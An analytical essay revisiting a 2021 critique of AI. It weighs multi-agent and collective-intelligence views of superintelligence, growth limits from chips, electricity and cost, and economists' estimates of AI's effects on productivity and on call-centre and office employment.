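Glen Weyl returned to his idea of a collective superintelligence in a December 2025 lecture. Columbia University reports that he located it in markets, democracies, corporations and religious communities. He said that "we are the superintelligence", and that the task is to get better at it.

Weyl's argument depends on common knowledge, meaning what people believe others believe. A crowd may privately agree that a policy is bad and still do nothing, because each person thinks the others support it. He cited research on the "50 Cent Army", which floods Chinese social media with distraction and division, and on Western voters who greatly misjudge how much violence their political opponents would tolerate. He expects AI systems trained on such a fractured society to inherit its instability. As a remedy, he favours tools like Community Notes, which attach a comment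 to a post only when people with different views rate the comment as helpful. He would also label every post with the communities that endorse or reject it.

It is reasonable to call a large company superhuman, because companies regularly design and build airliners and no individual could. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level. If ordinary minds working together can far surpass any one person, then superhuman ability has existed for centuries and evidently breaks no law of nature.

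Institutions also differ from a hypothetical machine in ways that matter for safety. Their members can resign, strike, leak documents or refuse an order, and most institutions move slowly enough for outsiders to respond.

### Teams of machines

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) are also suspicious of the idea of a single great mind, but they are optimistic that AI can surpass people in every intellectual field, a conclusion Siddarth and her co-authors would not welcome. They think companies are taking the wrong approach by building one model at a time, ranking single models on tests and planning for the arrival of "the" AGI. They expect deep breakthroughs to come from diverse groups of AI agents, which are AI systems that can carry out tasks and work with one another.

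They give three reasons for preferring groups. Members with different methods explore more possible solutions, so one can make progress where another gets stuck. Groups can also keep an unpopular idea alive. For decades most doctors blamed stomach acid for ulcers, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few researchers kept investigating bacteria and turned out to be right. Finally, a group can divide two jobs that one person can rarely do well together. Cautious members keep the results reliable, while bold members are often wrong but sometimes find something new.

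Singer and Garzino Demo write that "nothing in these mechanisms depends on specifically human features." They attribute the advantage to the structure of difficult problems, which are full of approaches that look promising but fail. The attack on HAWK, in which one AI agent revived an idea that another had dismissed, fits their account quite well.

This supports much of what the 2021 paper says about intelligence but removes the reassurance it seemed to offer that machines would need people. The footnote on course schedules argues that any computer system able to reach "other external computational systems" will do better by collaborating with them. Those other systems don't have to be people, so a team of AI agents could collaborate closely with one another and still work without human help. Siddarth and colleagues come close to this possibility when they complain that AI designers look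 for complementarity only "between machine units and processes" and forgo what the wider society could contribute. But whether people would contribute something that another machine couldn't depends on the task, and a general theory of intelligence can't establish it.

For now, diversity may be one thing people contribute. A hundred copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, and Singer and Garzino Demo think existing teams of agents don't yet have the variety the two are looking for. That gives people a role until someone trains agents that differ enough from one another, an engineering problem that might not take long to solve.

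People's preferences give them a more lasting role. A team of agents might guess from past records which courses a Wharton student wants, perhaps better than the student could explain. The student could still object to not being asked. That objection is about who has the right to decide, so it would be just as strong if the agents were smarter than everyone at Wharton.

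## Chips, electricity and money

Even if no theorem rules out superintelligence, building it might take more chips, power or money than anyone can supply. In their 2021 paper, Siddarth and colleagues reported that the compute used to train large models, measured in arithmetic operations, had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Under Moore's law, chip capacity doubled only every eighteen months, and that pace was slowing. They described the growth in compute as an "explosion relative to global available computing resources" and worried mostly about who controlled the compute.

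Computation that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold a year. If that rate had held from the paper's publication in 2021 until 2026, the largest training runs would now use roughly 200,000 times as much computation.

### Why the early growth ended

Actual growth has been much slower. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI (updated November 5, 2026), training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six times. Over five years, that comes to a 3,125-fold increase, with a range of about 1,000 to 7,800.

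The 3.4-month figure was already out of date in 2021. It comes from an OpenAI analysis of systems released between 2012 and 2017. By OpenAI's counts, GPT-3 used only about twice as much computation in 2020 as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had used in 2017. At the old rate, it would have used several hundred times as much.

Researchers could grow that fast at first because they started from almost nothing. The neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 ran on two graphics cards, and researchers could give its successors far more computation by adding cards. Later, cost became a serious obstacle. Epoch AI finds that each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year since 2023. At that pace, a developer who wanted 11.5 times as much computation each year would have to multiply spending by nearly eight annually. If a training run cost $5 million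 in 2021, spending at that growth rate would reach about $140 billion for a run in 2026.

The table compares the old rate with Epoch AI's measurements and with Moore's law. The last column shows what each rate would amount to over five years.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute at the 3.4-month rate | 11.5× | about 205,000× |
| Training compute as measured | 5× | 3,125× |
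| Cost of training | 3.5× | 525× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× | 98× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 7× |
| Moore's law, doubling every 18 months | 1.59× | 10× |

If training costs grow 3.5 times a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute as the year before, training compute would grow about 5.2 times a year, which is close to the measured rate. Most of the growth has therefore come from higher spending rather than better chips.

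### Chips, memory and time

Training compute has grown about twice as fast as chip supply. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leading laboratories have been able to grow faster than the supply because, as Epoch AI points out, others own or use most of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their share for a few years, but after that their growth will depend much more directly on how many chips factories make.

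Developers have also trained for longer, and this can't continue much further either. Epoch AI estimates that leading training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year and will reach nine months around 2027. Longer runs than that make little economic sense, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a rival who starts later can overtake them. Once runs stop getting longer, a developer who still wanted fivefold growth would have to double its share of the chip supply every year. A developer that started with a tenth of the supply would need all of it in a little over three years.

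AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) reports a shortage of this memory that should last until at least the end of 2027. Factories can make more, so the shortage is temporary, but it is expensive for anyone who needs the chips now.

Data centres also take time to build. Epoch AI estimates about two years for one that draws a gigawatt, enough power for roughly a million American homes. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

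### Electricity

According to the IEA, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, equivalent to a steady draw of about 55 gigawatts. The agency expected them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. In November 2026 it projected roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours, based on governments' stated policies, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

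Data centres use 3% of the world's electricity, so they are not about to exhaust the supply, but their demand is growing fast and is concentrated in a few places. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their consumption grew 17% that year, while overall electricity demand grew 3%. Data centres accounted for around half of the increase in US electricity demand, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

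Developers who can't get a grid connection quickly enough are planning their own gas plants, mostly in the United States. This may not save them much time, because orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025 and manufacturers are short of capacity. An AI data centre's demand can also swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that, to supply such a load reliably, a developer has to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of these gas projects have started clearing land or building.

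The IEA concludes that such bottlenecks make the faster forecasts for the next few years less likely. It also thinks demand could exceed its main projection after 2030, once investment has eased the bottlenecks. So electricity limits how fast and where companies can build, but these figures give no evidence of a permanent limit.

### What a leading model costs

The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% of that speed, training Grok 4 would take about 350 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $700 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

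If costs have kept rising by a factor of 3.5 each year, a leading training run in late 2026 costs several billion dollars. After four more years at that rate, a single run would cost over $500 billion. These are rough, order-of-magnitude estimates.

Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on all their capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by 75% to about $700 billion in 2026. Their spending already exceeds world investment in oil and gas production. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI as a whole at nearly $1 trillion a year. It writes on its dashboard that present trends "appear set to continue through 2030", but warns in its analysis of the laboratories' share of computing that speeding up chip production to keep pace would require "dramatic economic changes". For training costs, the warning seems more realistic than the dashboard's projection, unless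 AI revenue grows enormously.

Money could also run short faster than chips or electricity. The IEA notes that these companies can no longer fund everything themselves and will need large sums from investors, who can change their minds in a week. If spending on training stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as performance per dollar. A hundredfold increase would then take more than eleven years, compared with just under three at the present rate.

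The price of building a model excludes most organisations well before it stops the leading companies. A university can't spend several billion dollars on one model, and neither can most governments. As a result, fewer organisations can compete with the leading companies or check their results by repeating them.

### The argument that chips have nearly reached their limit

Shortages and prices can't show that AGI is impossible. That would take an argument that the necessary computation can't be had at any price, and Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, comes close to making one. He knows the hardware well. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he recalls that Nvidia's Blackwell chips eventually incorporated his findings on storing models in fewer bits. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 10, 2025), he argued that people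 who expect superintelligence treat computation as an abstract idea and forget that it is physical.

A chip has to bring data to the place where it does the arithmetic. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient, but they do less for moving data, where efficiency depends on distance. This is why a chip's larger memory caches are slower than its smallest one, even though they all use the same technology. Dettmers says it would be easy to put 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ operations a second) on one chip, but no memory could keep up.

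He then argues that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. For years, better graphics processors (GPUs) supplied that growth at roughly constant cost. Dettmers thinks their performance for the price peaked around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on improvements that each work only once, such as cutting the numbers a chip handles to 16 bits, then 8, then 4. He expected the gains from connecting chips more efficiently to run out in 2026 or 2027, and estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. He thinks a superintelligence would face the same limit, because it would also need exponentially growing resources to improve itself.

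Epoch AI's figures contradict the claim about 2018, since they show that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. But it barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Dettmers could fairly reply that Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic is one of the improvements he says can't be repeated.

An older forecast partly supports him. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and assumed that transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of one silicon atom. It predicted that this kind of chip would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations a second with 32-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 6.7 × 10¹³, so the predicted limit is about 1.5 to 15 times that speed. The limit applies to each chip, so companies can still get more computing power by buying more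 chips.

The larger gap in Dettmers's argument is that he never estimates how much computation AGI would need. If progress needs ever more resources, it will slow when the resources stop growing, but we can't tell from this whether it will slow before or after AGI.

His comparison with biology weakens his argument. He says human brains can't grow any larger because a pregnant woman couldn't take in enough energy for her own larger brain and her baby's. But a brain runs on about 20 watts, while the largest data centres draw nearly a gigawatt, as much as about 50 million brains. Physics therefore allows human-level intelligence on very little power, though today's chips may be too inefficient to reach it.

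Dettmers also defines AGI strictly, as a system that can do physical work as well as everything people do at a desk, and he thinks collecting enough data to train robots costs too much. He still considers AI useful. A month after the essay, he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and revealed that an AI model had written more than 95% of the essay's text.

### Dan Fu's reply

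Dan Fu, who leads work on kernels (the low-level programs that run on GPUs) at the cloud company Together AI, replied within a week in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers waste most of the capacity of the hardware they already have. Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform. When people use a finished model, the share is often below 10%.

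Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware. The models available in December 2025 had been trained on older chips, and nobody had yet seen what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips could do. A forecaster who judged the new chips by the existing models would therefore be relying on evidence from older hardware.

Raising utilisation in training from 20% to 100% would multiply the useful computation by five, which is only one year of growth in training compute at Epoch AI's rate. Full utilisation is also out of reach, because some of the waste comes from processors waiting for data, as Dettmers describes. Still, any extra computation would come from chips that companies have already paid for. There is more room for improvement in running finished models, where raising utilisation from 5% to 50% would let the same chips serve ten times as many people.

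Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects larger gains. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that engineers who design the model, the kernels and the chip together can turn a series of twofold improvements into a hundredfold one (nearly seven doublings). Designing them together can also tie a model to one kind of hardware. Patel says that DeepSeek shaped parts of its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that Google's chips run it poorly.

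Fu's reply therefore weakens Dettmers's timetable more than it weakens his view that efficiency gains eventually run out. The two debated in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026), an episode of The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck, and agreed that AI's value depends on how widely and how well people use it. Fu said that AI agents could now help write GPU kernels, which he considered the hardest test. If so, AI can help recover some of the wasted computation.

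### More results from the same chips

Hardware figures also leave out algorithmic efficiency, or getting the same result from less computation. Dettmers's own work in 2024 is an example. He tested a small open model, with 8 billion parameters, on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs to fix, and it solved essentially none. He found that it often copied function names slightly wrong, so its requests for information failed. A program that matched each wrong name to the nearest real one raised the score to 7%, and another that supplied missing closing tags raised it to 14%. Further changes brought it to 24%, one point below GPT-4o at the time.

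The first two fixes needed no new chips or retraining. But a fix like correcting a copying error can be made only once, so gains of this kind will continue only as long as engineers find new mistakes to fix.

The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Answering every ordinary internet search with a simple AI text reply would use less than 1% of the electricity that data centres use now. But the electricity used by AI-focused data centres still rose 50% in 2025, because more people were using AI and were asking it to make videos or work through long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short answer.

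Progress can also speed up without faster growth in training compute. Globaia summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which found the company's models improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier pace. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or three times the earlier one. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 to AI that helps researchers. Anthropic still needs a lot of computation, but a forecast based only on chips would have missed the change.

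### OpenAI and the Soviet planners

Siddarth and colleagues object that too few people direct this spending. They reported that AI had grown from a tiny share of the world's venture investment to more than 14% in 2020. Their comparison of OpenAI with Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, assumes that Microsoft invested its $1 billion in a single year.

Microsoft announced the investment in July 2019 as part of a multiyear partnership to build AGI on its cloud service, and OpenAI published GPT-3 ten months later. Outside estimates put the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run at several million dollars. If OpenAI had spent Microsoft's investment evenly over three years, it would have spent about $2.2 million per employee each year, a third of the figure used in the comparison. The Soviet figure was for one year and depends on an exchange rate for a currency that nobody could trade freely.

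The claim that this must be one of the largest sums such a small group has ever directed is also doubtful. Berkshire Hathaway, an American holding company with about 25 people at its head office, agreed in 2015 to buy an aircraft-parts maker for around $32 billion. The deal shows that a small staff can easily control a large sum, though it arguably isn't capital investment in the sense the claim intends, because a purchase only changes who owns the factories.

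The paper's broader claim about concentration has held up much better than its example. In 2025 the five companies in the IEA's count spent more than $1 billion a day. Most of the world's AI computing power is still outside the leading laboratories, but their share is growing. The paper was right about the direction, though the Gosplan comparison adds little to the case.

### What the failure of central planning shows

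Siddarth and colleagues also argue that central control doesn't work. Soviet planners couldn't see or act on everything that happened in factories and farms, so in practice people lower down made many of the decisions. The experts who later tried to make Eastern Europe a model of free markets failed in a similar way. Siddarth and colleagues expect the same kind of failure with AI, because a small group of engineers will build its own narrow values into systems that everybody else has to live with.

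Gosplan set targets for a whole economy, while a laboratory like OpenAI decides what to sell. Its customers can go elsewhere if they find the product useless, but a factory that disliked Gosplan's targets couldn't choose another planner. People who use a chatbot also supply much of the local knowledge when they describe their problem. The comparison would fit much better if a government let one system allocate its housing or medical care.

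A few executives are betting hundreds of billions of dollars on similar ideas about how AI will develop, so if they are wrong, they will all be wrong at once. Dettmers thinks this could happen soon. He argues that if better software improves models more than additional chips do, the companies with the most hardware will have "a liability and not an asset".

"How AI Fails Us" (2021) dismissed the AI competition between the West and China as false, arguing that both sides would end up with centralised control. It did not predict that Chinese companies would give away some of the best models.

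### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers set by training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt the models. In late 2026 the best ones come from China and are some months behind the leading closed models. *China's Open Weight Challenge and the Future of AI Economics* (2026), a podcast from the investment bank William Blair, says these cheap models are reshaping competition and making investors reconsider who will profit from AI.

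Dettmers sees open-weight models as a serious threat to the leading laboratories, and in 2025 he already preferred one, Kimi K2 Thinking, to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 for programming. Running a large open-weight model efficiently takes many chips and enough users to keep them busy, which gives large providers an advantage. He thinks better software could remove that advantage and let a small organisation run a 300-billion-parameter model as efficiently as OpenAI runs its own.

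Open weights also let small groups do useful research. Dettmers's team began its work on coding agents with 32 GPUs and five researchers. They asked a large open model to find and fix bugs in working code. The code usually had no bugs, but the model suggested many sensible improvements, which the team used as training examples without running expensive tests. After a few GPU-days of training on a company's private code, a model with 32 billion parameters could match or beat the larger model that had produced its training examples.

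This is close to what Siddarth and colleagues wanted, since a hospital or a city could adapt a model to its own needs without asking OpenAI. But the cheap work by Dettmers's team depended on expensive work by the Chinese company Z.ai, which trained the larger model. If Z.ai stopped publishing its weights, the team could keep using the old model but could not make the next one.

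## What AI has done to work and productivity

Siddarth and colleagues objected to the money going into AI partly because they feared that replacing workers would hold down wages without making the economy much more productive. A developer who tries to match people at their existing jobs will, if successful, build machines that take those jobs.

### Displacement and reinstatement

Their evidence comes largely from Daron Acemoglu, one of the seven, and the economist Pascual Restrepo, who distinguish two effects of technology on workers. Displacement, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, lowers labour's share of national income. Reinstatement, in which technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines, raises it. Electrification, for example, created new tasks for welders and machine operators.

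In the United States, displacement and the creation of new tasks roughly cancelled out between 1947 and 1987, while productivity grew quickly. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that over the next thirty years displacement rose to about 0.7% of labour demand a year, and that new tasks offset only about half of it. New tasks had once tended to help people with little education, but now favoured the well educated.

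Siddarth and colleagues also cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality in this period. That is a statistical attribution, and the paper lists industrial concentration, weaker regulation and an ideology hostile to collective institutions among the other changes in those decades.

These figures show how much harm one kind of automation can do, but not whether today's AI, including language models, is of that kind. Siddarth and colleagues concede that the automation of those decades did not use the tools people now call AI, and they connect it to AI only through the robotics of the 1980s. The paper's own example of a failed forecast is a reason for caution. In 1930 Keynes predicted that machines would soon make most workers unnecessary, but the next forty years were the best on record for labour.

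### Machines near human level

In their footnote against human parity, Siddarth and colleagues say that near-human machines replace workers for little gain. They compare this problem to the "uncanny valley", where people like robots and animated figures less when they look almost human.

The argument depends on flaws in the labour market. Suppose a firm pays someone $20 an hour, and the best job that person could otherwise find pays $15. A machine that does the same work for $19 an hour saves the firm $1 and costs the worker $5, so together they are $4 worse off. If the machine costs only $10, the firm saves $10 and the worker still loses $5, for a net gain of $5. In a perfect labour market, the worker would find an equally good job at once, so any saving would be a net gain.

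The economists Jones and Tonetti reach a compatible result in a model of automation. A firm switches from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. In the sectors Jones and Tonetti studied, the gap was at least three percentage points a year. If it lasted for ten years, a machine that cost the same as a person at the switch would cost about a quarter less.

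This weakens the advice that Siddarth and colleagues draw from their footnote. Human parity may be the least useful place to stop, but a developer can't achieve the larger gains without reaching it first. Productivity gains ten years later won't make up for losing a job at that point, so the footnote is a better argument for helping displaced workers than for avoiding the research.

In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans says he thinks adopting AI requires so much reorganisation that firms will do it only when the benefit is large. He is replying to a book in which Acemoglu and Simon Johnson warn of "so-so automation", which brings only small gains, such as self-checkout kiosks that work badly. Gans points out that demand for radiologists rose after AI experts had said to stop training them, but he still expected jobs in remote customer service to start falling fairly quickly.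 Some employers have evidently misjudged the benefit, though. *Where will call center workers go* mentions companies that dismissed their call-centre staff and rehired them shortly afterwards.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu put a number on AI's likely benefit in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the published version, starts from a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a saving in one part of the economy counts in proportion to that part's size. He wanted the effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. His ten-year estimate is the product of four numbers:

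0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0070.

AI could greatly shorten tasks that make up 19.9% of GDP. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, or 4.6% of GDP. In that 4.6%, AI cuts labour costs by 27%, and labour makes up 57% of total costs. Multiplying these three figures gives a productivity gain of 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. In the abstract of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu gives a slightly lower figure of no more than 0.66%.

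A large productivity gain in one job adds little to national output when that job employs a small share of workers. The United States has about 2.75 million customer service representatives, fewer than 2% of its workers. If every one of them became 25% more productive, national output would rise once, by less than half a percent.

The numbers in the formula are easier to dispute than the formula itself. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same four factors and got a result almost ten times as large.

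| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Acemoglu's 23% looks the weakest of these numbers. It comes from a study of computer vision and measures the share of tasks that were worth automating at the prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast therefore assumes that AI won't get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50%. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80%. Performance per dollar of AI chips has recently grown 49% a year, which means costs fell by about a third a year. Replacing the 23% with 50%, and changing nothing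 else, would more than double Acemoglu's estimate, to about 1.5%.

Aghion and Bunel's other changes are more debatable. Their 60% comes from research on the abilities jobs need rather than the tasks people do, and they have to assume that the share of tasks is close to the share of GDP. Their 40% includes an experiment that Acemoglu left out because its task was too narrowly defined, in which programmers gained 55.8%. They acknowledge the uncertainty and give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

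### Other estimates, and Acemoglu in 2026

Three OECD economists, who also build on Acemoglu's method, expect 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, according to an abstract reproduced by the Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*. Anthropic estimates 0.7 to 1.8 points, based on records of how people use Claude, *AI Economics* (2026) reports. Anthropic sells Claude, and people presumably bring it the tasks it does well, so the top of that range deserves some suspicion.

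Another objection is to what the four numbers leave out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu dismisses, without good arguments, both the new tasks AI may create for people and what he calls deepening automation, which means making machines better at work they already do. A better search algorithm, for example, raises output without displacing anyone. Aghion and Bunel add that AI may help people produce ideas, which could raise the growth rate permanently, whereas automating a fixed set of tasks raises it only until everyone has adopted the technology. They don't estimate this effect, because a list of several million possible new materials is worth little until somebody has tested the materials.

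Acemoglu's position has changed little. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that he expected AI to raise productivity by about 0.55% over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks. He thinks most research on AI and productivity exaggerates the benefit because it studies easy, well-defined tasks. He said "we really, really need something close to AGI" for really large gains from automation, and he doubts that AGI is near.

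In 2021, Acemoglu told newspaper readers to stop worrying about super-intelligence. He now says that AGI is "not just a theoretical issue" because productivity projections depend on it. Anyone forecasting ten years ahead has to assume something about the systems that will exist by then, and Acemoglu's low figure depends on his assumption that they won't be close to AGI. An economist who considered only present capabilities could describe 2026 but couldn't make a ten-year forecast.

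In August 2026, in Lichtenberg's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, Acemoglu criticised people on the left who refuse to credit AI with any ability. He said you would need to have "your head in the sand" to think it is a stochastic parrot, a program that strings likely words together without meaning. He praised its work on mathematical proofs. But he saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, and he said employment in customer service had barely changed.

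### Studies of individual workers

Some of economists' best evidence that AI can help workers also comes from customer service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied about 5,000 support agents at an American firm that gradually introduced a tool to suggest replies during online chats. Because some agents got the tool before others, the researchers could compare people doing the same job with and without it. According to Aghion and Bunel, agents with the tool were 14% more productive in the first month and about 25% more after three months. In other experiments, professionals such as consultants and managers gained 25 to 40% on typical tasks.

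Randomised trials can establish cause and effect, but only for the tasks and tools they test. In early 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks from their own open-source projects. The programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026. The programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

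### Call centres and other office jobs

None of these experiments shows what happens to jobs. If each agent handles more calls, a firm can hire fewer agents, or it can cut prices and attract more customers.

Call centres give the clearest picture so far. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarter-end readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest year-on-year fall was the steepest.

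Revelio Labs also compares call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two grew together before ChatGPT, but since then call centres have stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing. A general slump in hiring would have hurt both, so the comparison suggests a cause specific to call centres, and chatbots are the obvious candidate. It doesn't prove that chatbots are responsible, because companies may have other reasons for cutting support staff.

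Most people who leave do not move to better jobs. Of those who change jobs, 10.8% go into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7 to 13% higher. Half end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. This roughly matches the assumption in the footnote on near-human machines that a displaced worker's next job is worse than the last, although some of these people probably left by choice.

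In the United States the fall is smaller. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, cites official counts showing that the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 in 2026. A consultancy quoted there thinks the real drop is nearer 10%. Acemoglu's phrase "barely budged" is a fair description of a 3.7% drop. But 30 to 45% of American call-centre staff leave every year, so an employer can shrink the workforce without dismissing anyone, and the change may attract little notice.

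The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines was still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, though that figure covers much more than phone work. Fortune (2026) reports that AI may also help workers in poorer countries compete for jobs. An early AI feature that translated eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington thinks easier translation now lets companies trade labour across borders in a similar way. If so, some of the call-centre jobs that rich countries lose will have gone to people abroad. Siddarth and colleagues expected automation to do the most damage in poor countries, and it is too early to rule that out.

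Evidence from other office jobs is more mixed. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues (2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to others. Industries more exposed to AI have added jobs more slowly since the second half of 2022, above all in Germany, Australia and the United States, according to a Goldman Sachs report covered by the Korean journalist 이 (2026) in *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다*. ChatGPT was not released until 30 November 2022, so something else must have started that slowdown. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) suggests a possible cause. Finance, information and professional services, which produce over 40% of American GDP, have lost jobs since late 2022 while their output grew, partly because companies had hired too many people during the pandemic.

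### National statistics

American productivity has recently looked strong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, revised up from a first estimate of 3.6% and the fastest since 2020. Growth over the full year was 2.4%, revised up from the 2.1% in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

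The yearly figure was revised by 0.3 points, about four times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year, so nobody could find an effect that small in these data. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 points should be visible over a longer period. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, but this is weak evidence of an AI effect because the current period began three years before ChatGPT, the previous one included a financial crisis, and the average since 1947 is 2.2%. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, an effect that TFP is meant to exclude.

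The figures count against the 2021 paper's claim that the focus on AI was "already slowing productivity growth". AI investment has since grown enormously, and American productivity growth has sped up, though AI may not be the cause. The paper's worry about how the gains would be divided has held up better. Workers received 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation over the year, less than a third as fast as productivity. But workers' share was falling long before language models, so these figures don't show that AI is responsible.

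AI can also become much more capable without raising GDP much, because GDP measures sales. A proof of a famous conjecture may take extraordinary ability and add almost nothing to national output. Many firms are still only testing AI. In a January 2026 survey of business economists, summarised in WICPA's *Survey* (2026), 15% reported widespread use at their companies, 35% moderate use in some teams, and 48% pilot projects.

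Economists who expect AI to advance quickly still expect its economic effects to take longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 61% chance that AI in 2030 would at least be able to run research laboratories semi-autonomously and complete five-day coding tasks. Yet their median forecast for annual GDP growth was only 2.5%, compared with 2.0% or less in typical official and private forecasts. Some expected human labour to remain a bottleneck, and others pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. Even in a scenario where AI outperforms people at many tasks and runs companies as well as a good chief executive, they expected growth of about 3.5%.

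### Technology, adoption and incentives

Some of the limits in this evidence come from present technology. *Where will call center workers go* puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a person and pennies with an AI agent. At those prices, most companies would already have switched if AI could handle the calls. Customers' preference for talking to people explains part of the delay, but the essay's short answer is that "the tech isn't there yet". Acemoglu likewise says that AI needs "a lot of detailed babysitting". The next model could remove limits like these, so they are a poor basis for a ten-year forecast.

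Slow adoption is a more durable explanation, though economists often rely too heavily on the history of electricity to predict it. Early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered ones, with machines in rows along a central shaft. The large gains came only in the 1910s, when each machine got its own motor and managers could rearrange the floor. Aghion and Bunel apply electricity's thirty-year lag to AI, starting from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, and conclude that the gains are due about now. Starting from ChatGPT instead would put them in the 2050s. The comparison shows that reorganising work takes time, but we can't use it to predict when the gains will arrive.

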